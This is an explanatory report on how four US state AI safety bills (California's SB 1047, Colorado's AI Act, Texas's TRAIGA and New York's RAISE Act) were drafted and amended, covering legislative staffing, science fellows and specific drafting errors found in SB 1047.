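# Technical expertise and drafting quality in state AI legislation: SB 1047, the Colorado AI Act, Texas's TRAIGA and New York's RAISE Act

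## What are the four bills, and how does a state write one?

Congress has passed no general law regulating artificial intelligence, so states have acted instead. State legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a newsletter from a firm that tracks state legislation.

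California's SB 1047, Colorado's AI Act, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are four of the best-known state AI bills, and all of them changed a great deal after they were introduced. Some of the changes fixed wording that did not work, while others altered the policy because influential people disliked it. Critics of a bill have an incentive to present a policy they dislike as a drafting error, so it helps to understand the bills, the vocabulary and the legislative process before judging any of them.

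### The four bills

SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, aimed to prevent AI catastrophes. Under the main test in the version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the bill covered only AI models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that kills many people or does $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it singled out models by size and ignored how risky their uses were, and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. In 2025 California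 passed a milder law, SB 53, which makes developers of the largest models disclose their safety practices. New York later borrowed much of its text.

Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205) instead addresses software that helps make what statutes call "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it required the makers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings in May 2024. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it before it took effect. Rodriguez told CBS News (2026), "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time." The General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes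 the replacement, SB 26-189, which he also sponsored. The new law requires notices, technical documentation and a chance for human review.

The first version of TRAIGA resembled the Colorado AI Act. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the Texas House, filed it in December 2024. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* shares Colorado's categories of high-risk systems and consequential decisions, and its yearly impact assessments. After the technology industry and free-market groups attacked the bill, Capriglione filed a much smaller version in March 2025, which became law. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. It also restricts what government bodies may do with AI and creates a "sandbox", a programme in which companies can test systems without the usual licences.

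The RAISE Act covers the same subject as SB 1047. Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025. The text that passed, archived in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required large developers to write a safety protocol and report any safety incident within 72 hours. It also forbade them to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it. The amended law drops the deployment ban and follows SB 53 closely.

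| Bill | Introduced | Final vote | Governor | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 7 Feb 2024 | 29 Aug 2024 | Vetoed 29 Sept 2024 | None |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | 10 Apr 2024 | 8 May 2024 | Signed 17 May 2024 | 1 Feb 2026, then 30 June 2026; repealed before either duty date could bind anyone |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 May 2026 | 12 May 2026 | Signed 14 May 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 |
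| Texas HB 1709 | 23 Dec 2024 | None | None | None |
| Texas HB 149 | 14 Mar 2025 | 1 June 2025 | Signed 22 June 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 Mar 2025 | 12 June 2025 | Signed 19 Dec 2025 | 90 days after signing, as first written |
| RAISE Act amendment | 6 Jan 2026 | 11 Mar 2026 | Signed 27 Mar 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 |

California dates missing from the legislature's own pages come from FastDemocracy, a bill tracker. Missing Texas dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Missing New York dates come from Andrews's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

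### The technical vocabulary

An AI model of the kind these bills cover consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how an input turns into an output. To train the model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error in the results, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The total number of additions and multiplications this takes is the model's training compute. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies.

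The usual threshold, 10^26 operations, is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. SB 1047 defines a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its maximum, would reach the threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum, so a real training run would take longer. The number appeals to legislators because a company can estimate how many operations a training run will use before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

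Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A software firm might, for example, fine-tune a general chatbot on insurance claims. This normally costs far less than training a model from scratch, but it leaves the model with two makers, which complicates a statute meant to hold one of them responsible. SB 1047 treated the fine-tuner as a developer in its own right only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, three tenths of the main threshold, and cost more than $10 million.

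Distillation produces a capable model cheaply by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can fall well below a compute threshold and still do much of what the larger one does. As passed, the RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, compared with $100 million for a model trained in the ordinary way. MultiState notes that the amended law leaves out distilled models.

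A developer makes an AI system and a deployer puts it to use. If a supermarket chain hires with software that ranks job applicants, the company that sells the software is the developer and the chain is the deployer. Real supply chains are longer. The ranking software may run on a language model from another company, fine-tuned by a third, and drafters have to decide which of these companies count as developers. The final Texas text defines a developer in one sentence, as a person who develops an AI system that someone provides in the state. Colorado's new definition has three branches and several exclusions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers sellers, component makers, and anyone who deliberately changes a system so that it comes under the law.

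### How the wording of a bill comes about

A bill starts with a legislator, whom Californians call its author, but somebody else has often done much of the thinking. California formally calls such outsiders "sponsors", though in Colorado a sponsor is a legislator. SB 1047 had three sponsors, all advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In Texas, Capriglione worked more openly and circulated a draft before filing. By early November 2024, LexisNexis' *Major AI Bill Coming to TX Next Year* (2024) had likened it to Colorado's law. Opponents write text too. BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a marked-up copy of Colorado's act on the legislature's website, bears the software industry association's name and a date seven months after the governor signed the law.

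Next, the legislature's own lawyers turn the idea into statutory text. They serve all members on all subjects and mostly work out of public view. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) unusually prints the drafter's name and telephone extension on the front page. In California, the Legislative Counsel also writes a digest, a plain summary at the top of the bill.

Committees do much of the rewriting, and the four states differ a good deal in how they do it. California's committees publish long staff analyses. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for the bill's first hearing, is 38 pages long and goes through the definitions one by one. A later analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee proposed amendments to "clarify and strengthen" the text. The bill went through ten amended versions between March and August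 2024, five in each chamber, all of which appear in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024).

Colorado moved much faster. The 2024 bill went from introduction to final vote in 28 days, and its 2026 replacement took 11. Two weeks after Rodriguez introduced the 2024 bill, a committee adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), which replaced everything below the enacting clause with new text. Eight more amendments followed.

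Texas committees can also replace a bill's text with a "committee substitute". The Senate print of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) records one, which the committee approved 11–0 in May 2025. In New York, each round of amendment produces a new print with its own letter, and the RAISE Act passed as print B. The letter matters because provisions can change between prints. Bores's first version required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but neither provision is in print B. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) nevertheless lists both among the provisions that the 2026 amendment removed.

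After committee, the full chamber can amend the bill again, sometimes minutes before a vote. Capriglione added two provisions to TRAIGA on the House floor the day it passed 146 to 3, according to the advocacy group TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). One banned AI systems made to produce certain sexual material. Colorado's House made its last change to the 2024 act at third reading, the final stage of debate, and the Senate accepted the House's amendments the same day.

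Then the bill goes to the governor. In California, the governor can sign or veto it, and Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the roughly 1,200 bills he received in 2024 (CalMatters, 2024). A California governor who likes a bill's aim but finds a fault in its text cannot correct it at that point. Polis, in the same position, signed and asked the legislature to fix the law later. In New York, the governor can negotiate corrections before signing, through a chapter amendment. The governor agrees on changes with the sponsor and the legislature's leaders and signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes a second bill with those changes. They can range from making technical corrections to seriously weakening the law. Hochul had six months to negotiate over the RAISE Act.

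Even after both chambers pass a bill and the governor signs it, agencies may still settle a great deal, including what the law covers. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its compute thresholds from 2027. The amended RAISE Act gives rule-making power to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules for the state's new act in August and asked the public to help choose between two tests for whether the law covers a tool. The choice will determine whether some of the most common recruiting software is covered, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026).

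### What counts as a drafting error

So many people work on a bill that some of its wording will go wrong. A drafting error is wording that doesn't do what its author meant, that nobody can obey, or that readers can reasonably interpret in conflicting ways. Six kinds are common enough to need names, and an imaginary state law on delivery robots can illustrate them.

- Leftover text: an amendment abolishes the Robot Board, but section 9 still tells companies to send the Board their accident reports.
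- Loophole: the law covers robots over 50 kilograms, so a manufacturer sells a 60-kilogram robot as two halves that the buyer clips together.
- Impossible duty: before each sale, the manufacturer must certify that no buyer will ever misuse the robot.
- Ambiguous word: robots must give way to "vehicles", and nobody can tell whether a bicycle is one.
- Tangled definitions: an "operator" is anyone who controls a "covered robot", and a "covered robot" is any robot that has an operator.
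- A measure that misses its target: the legislature worries about speed, and the law limits weight.

The last kind is the hardest to tell from a policy dispute, because it depends on what the author intended. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 used size as a poor guide to danger looks like an example, but Wiener and the legislature had chosen size deliberately. The veto was therefore a policy disagreement, unless someone shows that the threshold failed to serve the legislature's own aims.

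Four kinds of evidence can show that an error was real. The best is an admission by the author, and SB 1047 has a clear example. According to a footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the words "in 2024" had stayed in the definition of a covered model by accident during earlier amendments, and Wiener, the bill's author, had agreed to remove them. A committee's finding of a defect is also enough.

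A corrective amendment is also good evidence if it fixes the wording without changing the law's aim. New York's removal of distilled models does not qualify by itself, because it was part of a bargain between the governor and the legislature, and one side may simply have wanted a narrower law.

The remaining kind of proof is a court ruling on the text, which is a stricter standard than a court order that stops a law. A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's first act on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). But the court acted at the joint request of the state's attorney general and xAI, the AI company that had sued, and left the merits for later.

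An opponent's complaint counts only when one of these four things backs it up. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that several of Colorado's draft rules impose "operationally infeasible requirements". This alleges impossible duties, in the terms above. It may well be right, and the attorney general's staff had already revised the draft once after hearing from industry. But the Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for compliance, and a duty that is merely expensive can look impossible to them.

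## Who in the four legislatures understood the technology?

When a trade association tells a committee that a duty is technically impossible, someone in the legislature has to check the claim, and few legislators can do that without help. Only about 4% of them have trained as scientists, engineers or health professionals, according to Jones, Kaye and Fineberg's *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). The paper counts more than 7,500 elected officials in the statehouses of the states and territories, so 4% is about 300 people. Some of those are doctors, and the number who have ever trained a machine-learning model must be far smaller.

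At least 38% of state legislators hold a graduate or professional degree, according to State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures*, but most of those degrees must be in fields other than technology. Many members also lack the time to learn a new subject. Only ten of the fifty legislatures are full-time, and Jones, Kaye and Fineberg note that more than a fifth of members are typically new after an even-year election. A member who learns what a compute threshold does may have left office by the time the law needs amending.

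### Time, staff and lawyers

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) groups the fifty state legislatures by the time the job takes, the pay and the number of staff. NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) places California and New York in the top group of four, and Colorado and Texas among 26 "hybrids". Hybrid legislators spend about three quarters of a full-time job on legislative work and earn on average half as much as full-time legislators, so most need another income.

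| | California | New York | Texas | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL category | Full-time | Full-time | Hybrid | Hybrid |
| Regular session | Nearly 210 days, every year | January to June, every year | At most 140 days, every other year | About 4.6 months, every year |
| Staff during session, 2021 | 2,000–3,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 300–499 |
| Seats | 120 | 213 | 181 | 100 |
| Staff per legislator | 17–25 | 9–14 | 6–11 | 3–5 |
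| Office that drafts bills | Office of Legislative Counsel | Legislative Bill Drafting Commission | Texas Legislative Council | Office of Legislative Legal Services |
| Science fellows when the first bill passed or failed | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The session lengths for California and Texas come from CalMatters' *How does California's government compare to other states'?*, and Colorado's comes from Pew Research Center. The staff numbers come from NCSL's 2021 census, which counts everyone at work during a session, including receptionists. The ratios are the staff numbers divided by the number of seats.

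The Texas legislature has plenty of staff but very little time. Over two years it can sit for 140 days in regular session, compared with roughly 420 in California. Colorado's legislature meets every year but has far fewer staff. It can still build expertise in some areas, and its Joint Budget Committee has a director and 15 analysts, according to NCSL. But that committee works on a budget every year, whereas AI bills were new in 2024 and the legislature had had little chance to build similar expertise in them.

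Political scientists usually measure this sort of capacity with the Squire Index, which Peverill Squire devised in 1992. It compares a legislature with Congress on pay, days in session and staff, weighted equally, and a score of 1 means equality with Congress. *A Squire Index Update* extends the scores to 2021. *Comparing Three Measures of Legislative Professionalism* found the index in 62% of the relevant publications from 2020 to 2023.

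*The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig 2025) uses the index to rank 43 legislatures and counts the AI bills each considered in 2023 and 2024. California, Pennsylvania, New York and Massachusetts were the most professional. Texas ranked 24th but had the seventh-most AI bills. Colorado is far behind California on two of the index's three components, with a session about half as long and fewer than a third as many staff per member.

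Langehennig cites research showing that more professional legislatures are more likely to consider scientifically grounded laws and to take on complex regulation. Other researchers have linked weak capacity to copying bills. But the index of professionalism measures time, pay and headcount, so a legislature could score well on it without employing anyone who understands the technology.

The lawyers in the drafting offices know how to write a statute, but they depend on the member, or on whoever is advising the member, for the facts about how companies train models. A well-drafted bill can therefore still be based on a technical mistake.

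The four states publish different kinds of documents about their bills, which makes the states harder to compare. California's committees publish long analyses, while Texas's committee analyses are mostly short summaries of what a bill does. Colorado's nonpartisan staff publish summaries and cost estimates. In New York, the main explanatory document is a memo from the bill's sponsor, who has little reason to point out its faults. California's errors are easier to find because its legislature pays people to look for them and publishes the results. A count of known errors would therefore make California's legislature look the most careless, even though it is the best staffed of the four.

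### The legislators who carried the bills

Bores had the most relevant training of the five main authors. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked for the data-analysis company Palantir before his election. Capriglione studied physics and then went into business. Wiener and Gounardes are lawyers. Rodriguez had been a sponsor of one earlier technology law, Colorado's 2021 consumer privacy act.

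A technical degree is of limited help in drafting a law. Knowing how a neural network learns doesn't help a legislator predict how a court will read a definition, and Bores's bill was rewritten like the others.

Andrew Zwicker, a physicist and New Jersey state senator, argues in *A Culture of Science-Informed Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that scientific training gives legislators more insight into subjects such as AI regulation. He puts at least as much weight on the general habits it teaches: breaking a hard problem into parts, reading quickly into an unfamiliar subject, judging sources, and changing one's mind when the facts require it. If Zwicker is right, a legislature could hire staff with many of these skills instead of waiting for voters to elect members who have them.

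### The fellow who worked on SB 1047

California has done something similar since 2009 through a science fellows programme run by the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that scientists set up in 1988 at the legislature's request. Science fellows are scientists, engineers or doctors who spend about a year working for a legislature or a state agency. They summarise research, analyse bills, organise hearings and write memos. CCST has trained 172 fellows with doctorates.

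Alberts (2025), one of the programme's founders, and four co-authors recall in *15 Years of California's Science & Technology Policy Fellowship* that some legislators resisted at first because they saw scientists as arrogant and narrow-minded and didn't want to take orders from them. The early selection interviews resembled oral exams and picked excellent researchers, but a few of them struggled to give quick answers from limited information. CCST now ranks candidates on leadership potential first and on scientific and technical ability last, and it gives new fellows a month of training in how the legislature works. The programme looks for scientists who can work as generalists, since fellows spend much of their time on subjects they never studied.

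Some evidence suggests that fellows make a difference. In a survey of 67 former fellows, 89% said that their legislative office had changed course after they corrected a technical misunderstanding, and 56% said that this happened weekly or monthly. Sam Blakeslee, a California senator, told the programme's evaluators that fellows can recognise when lobbyists are misusing poor science. The survey may overstate the fellows' influence, because they were judging it themselves and the article comes from people connected with a programme that has to raise money. Even so, if an office changed course every month, it must have been getting a lot wrong.

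One fellow, Slater Sharp, worked directly on SB 1047. He had a doctorate in neurobiology from Harvard and belonged to the 2024 class of fellows (CCST, 2024). He and Josh Tosney, now chief consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, prepared the committee's June 2024 analysis of the bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). The committee later hired Sharp as a senior consultant. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, announced his return at a hearing in March 2026, calling him "our former science fellow" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

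Sharp and Tosney caught several drafting errors in the bill. They also questioned its fine-tuning threshold, below which the original developer stayed responsible for altered copies of its model. To see whether this was reasonable, they compared the data used to train a model with the data needed to alter one. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens at most. GPT-4's reported training data was 65 million times that amount. A customer could thus alter a model with a tiny fraction of the computing that would shift responsibility away from the original developer. Sharp and Tosney doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range.

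The two analysts reasoned well from weak sources. They warned that the 13 trillion figure, which came from a leak posted on Twitter, might be unreliable, and they relied on an investment firm's blog for the size of current models. They also repeatedly wrote "ChatGPT4", which confuses the chatbot with the model behind it. A machine-learning engineer would have had better sources and avoided that mistake, but might not have checked whether the bill's parts were consistent with each other.

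The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Committee Staff* page lists just three consultants, a secretary and a current science fellow. Sharp is one of the consultants, so two of the four people available to analyse bills came through the fellowship.

The other three states had less of this help. New York announced its first six fellows, funded by two private foundations, in August 2024, about six months before Bores introduced the RAISE Act, according to the Simons Foundation's *First Class of New York State Science Policy Fellows Announced* (2024). The profiles in the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *NYS Science Policy Fellowship* list doctorates in fields such as inorganic chemistry, biomedical engineering and kinesiology, the study of movement, but none in computing. New York divided the six fellows between its agencies and its legislature.

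Colorado had only a $100,000 grant, awarded in 2023, to plan a fellowship. Jones, Kaye and Fineberg do not include the state in their spring 2025 list of seven states with programmes, so the legislature had no fellow to review the AI Act during the 28 days it considered the bill in 2024. Texas appears neither on that list nor among the states with planning grants.

### A test on watermarking bills

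A shortage of expertise matters for drafting only if it affects the wording of bills. Bills on AI-generated content can be used to check whether it does, because they use technical terms whose meanings engineers mostly agree on.

Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 legislative documents from January 2022 to January 2025 for *AI Watermarking*. Thirty-six were failed bills and seven were laws. Most came from Congress and the states, with a few from the European Union. Two researchers sorted the contents into themes. Their agreement score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

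In public debate, people use "watermarking" to mean several different things. Strictly, a watermark is a detectable pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels. Metadata is information attached to the file, and it can disappear when someone takes a screenshot. A detector is a program that estimates whether AI made a finished piece of content. If a bill required companies to "watermark" their output without specifying which of these was required, a company might not know whether a metadata tag was enough.

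Fábrega and colleagues found loosely defined terms in the bills they studied. Six bills regulated AI without defining it. Others defined "artificial intelligence" as technology that creates new text, images or video, which specialists would call generative AI, one branch of the field. Few documents discussed the underlying models, and some mentioned them without defining them. One bill defined an "AI-generating entity" as an entity that "generates, creates, or otherwise produces AI-generated materials". Read literally, that covers both the company that builds a piece of software and an advertising agency that uses it to make a picture. The drafters of the four bills had to make the same distinction between developers and deployers.

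The study reports "notable disconnects" between policy and technical practice. It also points out that every method of tracking AI content has serious limitations, so a law cannot rely on a label to stop determined fraudsters, however well it defines the label.

Still, not all of these findings should count as drafting errors. A bill against deceptive election videos may work without defining AI if it defines the videos. Calling generative AI "artificial intelligence" is unidiomatic but harmless when the statute defines the term. The undefined terms and the "AI-generating entity" are more worrying, because two reasonable readers could disagree about whom the law binds. The sample also consists mostly of failed bills, some of which might have improved in committee. It shows that the terms legislators use in bills often don't match those engineers use. It doesn't show whether well-staffed legislatures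 do better, which would require comparing the same kind of bill across states.

### Can a legislature borrow its experts?

Many people would say that legislators don't need to understand the technology themselves as long as they have access to people who do. Legislators vote on bridges and drug prices without being engineers or pharmacists, and they learn what they need from hearings, letters and phone calls to experts. In 2024, California had more AI experts within driving distance of its capitol than almost anywhere else in the world.

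Experts who volunteer usually want something. SB 1047's three outside sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a group that regards AI as a possible cause of human extinction. When Sharp and Tosney had to explain the purpose of a puzzling exemption, they gave the intent "according to the author and sponsors", so the outside groups were helping to explain the bill to the committee.

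The companies that build the models know even more about them, and their trade associations took the other side. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem with the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation tends to serve the firms it regulates. A few firms have a great deal at stake, while the public's interest is spread across many people, so the firms make more effort. This can happen without corruption if officials depend on the industry for their understanding of it.

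Experts with a stake in a bill can still be right about it. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, showed that one provision of SB 1047 placed contradictory demands on developers, and the committee's staff quoted the argument and proposed deleting the provision. The Chamber also called some requirements impractical or even "technically infeasible". Sharp and Tosney disagreed with it on the bill as a whole and wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous". They could use the Chamber's knowledge because they could test its claims one at a time. A legislature with nobody to do this has to choose between lobbyists on some other basis, such as party, friendship or the volume of lobbying.

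The number of organisations taking a side would have been a poor guide to technical understanding. Nineteen organisations registered outright opposition to SB 1047 in June 2024, including the major technology associations and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply traffic barriers for roadworks. The bill's supporters included several small AI research groups with real technical knowledge and a strong prior commitment to AI safety.

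Outside help is harder to trace in the other three states, which have no formal counterpart to California's list of sponsors. Rodriguez and Capriglione both took part in a multistate working group of legislators interested in AI, which was convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. BSA, the software association, marked up Colorado's act after it became law. This means that legislators in those states were also learning about AI from organisations with a stake in the result, though it doesn't prove that a company wrote any particular clause.

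In-house experts have loyalties too. Committee consultants work for the chair, and Sharp worked in Bauer-Kahan's personal office between his two periods with the committee. The SB 1047 analysis opens with a letter in which AI company employees warn of human extinction, and its summary describes the bill's main duties as the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect. An opponent of the bill could fairly call this advocacy. But the analysis is signed, its reasoning is open to challenge, and its authors severely criticised the drafting of a bill they favoured.

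Neutral advice also needs funding. California forbids legislators and their employees to take money or gifts from anyone but the state for legislative work, but exempts CCST's fellows, according to the digest of California Legislature's *SB 698* (2023). The fellowship began with money from the foundation of Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. According to Omidyar Network's *Launching the Legislative Academy on AI to Support California Policymakers*, CCST's separate AI policy initiative, which runs an academy on AI for policymakers, got its seed funding from Irwin Jacobs, a co-founder of the chip company Qualcomm.

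This does not mean that the fellows favour chip makers. An independent committee selects them, and the state has put $31.5 million into the programme since 2019, enough to fund up to ten fellows a year indefinitely. CCST still depends mainly on philanthropy for the other five to seven. Alberts and his colleagues acknowledge that the state money came partly because California had a budget surplus.

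Chatbots are now the cheapest source of outside expertise. Carvão and colleagues, a team based mostly at Harvard, report that many policymakers and analysts already use commercial language models to interpret and even score AI bills. The team objects that the answers change with the model and the wording of the question, and that the values behind a score are rarely visible. An overworked aide can get a confident-sounding summary of a bill in seconds without learning which priorities shaped it.

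To test the commercial models, the researchers built a system that scores how strongly a proposal emphasises each of five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. They interviewed specialists, analysed the language of policy documents, and wrote scoring rubrics. Then they compared the commercial models with a model they had calibrated to those rubrics. They concluded that the commercial models "flatten" the proposals, blurring differences in emphasis that the scores should reveal.

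That is a good reason not to let a chatbot rank competing bills. It is weaker evidence that the models read badly, because the team judged them against its own model, and a disagreement between two models doesn't show which is right. Commercial models also improve quickly, so the result may not hold for the next ones. The test concerned what a bill emphasises, whereas an aide looking for drafting errors would ask narrower questions, such as whether a developer can obey section 4 without breaking section 9, and could check the answer against the text.

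## Which drafting errors were found in California's SB 1047?

Three Senate committees approved SB 1047 without a vote against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*.

Four weeks later, Sharp and Tosney (2024) analyzed the text for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explaining what was wrong with each faulty provision and supplying new wording. Wiener accepted all of the committee's amendments at the hearing on 18 June (CalMatters transcript). Among other changes, they simplified the definition of "developer" and closed a loophole for copied models.

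A few of these defects were smaller than the staff thought, and some of the repairs went wrong.

### Judging a model before it exists

Under the March version of the bill, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The developer had to allow for changes others might later make to the model and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

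Lobbyists noticed the problem quickly. In a letter of 26 March, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) pointed out that developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and they cannot test a model they have not trained. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether.

Wiener's spring amendments renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, but a developer who wanted the exemption at the outset still had to judge a model before training it. Sharp and Tosney proposed deleting this provision based on the Chamber's argument.

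The Chamber had overstated its case, though. A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model if it first put safeguards in place, including cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a written safety plan. It could seek the determination again after testing the finished model, a route the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) had described in its April analysis. Such testing was also feasible. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the Assembly hearing that it took weeks and cost at most a few per cent of a $100 million training run.

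The exemption also made sense for a company whose model would be weaker than existing models already known to be harmless. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued that such a company only had to point this out. The June text also protected developers who predicted wrongly in good faith, if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until they complied. The defect was therefore real for frontier models, for which nobody could make an honest prediction, but it did not ban any models.

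The Chamber's objection to the drafting succeeded, but deleting the exemption made the bill stricter. Every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety plan and assess the model before release. Sharp and Tosney also had a policy reason for the deletion, since the bill assumed that all models above a certain size were risky and it made little sense to exempt some of them.

### Defining the harm

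The bill required developers to prevent "critical harms", but it defined a critical harm only as "a harm listed in paragraph (1) of subdivision (n)". That paragraph defined a different term, "hazardous capability", as a model's capability to enable any of several disasters. Readers could still identify the critical harms by following the cross-reference to that list.

A capability counted as hazardous only if a listed harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The text did not make clear whether this condition also limited critical harms.

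The bill also contained a worse drafting error, which Sharp and Tosney did not mention. Amendments shortly before the hearing had changed the comparison so that it ignored only covered models that did not qualify for the limited duty exemption. To decide whether its model had a hazardous capability, a developer therefore had to know which other models were exempt. But a model was exempt only if it lacked hazardous capabilities, so each term depended on the other. Mowshowitz had welcomed the change because it let developers compare a new model with the harmless ones already available, and he was right about the aim.

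The committee solved both problems by dropping "hazardous capability" and listing the disasters under "critical harm". It missed one use of the old term, in a clause about testing, which later amendments removed.

The condition also excluded too many harms. Sharp and Tosney wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator could just as easily have stabbed people themselves. The example is a little careless, since the bill at that stage required at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own, and one robot with a knife would be unlikely to cause that much. But the reasoning holds for a thousand robots, or for any disaster that determined people could already cause by ordinary means.

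According to Wiener and the outside sponsors, the condition was meant to protect developers whose models repeat information anyone could find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced it with an exemption for harms caused by "publicly accessible" information. Sharp and Tosney admitted that this solution was "imperfect" for two reasons. First, AI developers would in effect gain some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites against liability for what their users post. Second, the information might be online only because another advanced AI had produced it. If one model published instructions for a weapon, the exemption would cover every later model that repeated them.

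Wiener promised to keep working on the wording. The bill's final text exempts information only if it is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from a source other than a covered model. That deals with the second problem for the largest models, but the output of a smaller model could still count as a public source.

The phrase "ordinary person" was meant to stop a developer from escaping liability when its model pieced together obscure virology papers that only an expert could use. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the phrase unclear because the "ordinary person" of the law may not know even basic facts about computers. The next version of the exemption, in Wiener's 2025 bill SB 53, dropped the phrase. According to the California State Assembly's summary, it covers information available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a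 foundation model, a wider category than covered models.

The clause on models that act on their own took several attempts too. It originally covered conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it. But most serious crimes require a particular state of mind, such as intent, and the clause did not specify whether to assume that the hypothetical human had it. The June amendments added "with the necessary mental state", which Mowshowitz considered a harmless technical fix. A reader commented on his post that almost anything is a crime if one assumes the right mental state. The final version covered only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

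### "Refrain" and "full shutdown"

The June text told developers to "refrain from" releasing a covered model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Sharp and Tosney cited Merriam-Webster, which defines "refrain" as keeping oneself from doing something, especially from following a passing impulse. They concluded that the bill "arguably" required developers only to try their best.

This is the weakest of the committee's findings. A judge would probably have read the bill as a prohibition, just as a court order telling a man to refrain from contacting his former wife forbids him to contact her. But the correction had no drawback. The new text says that a developer "shall not" use or release such a model.

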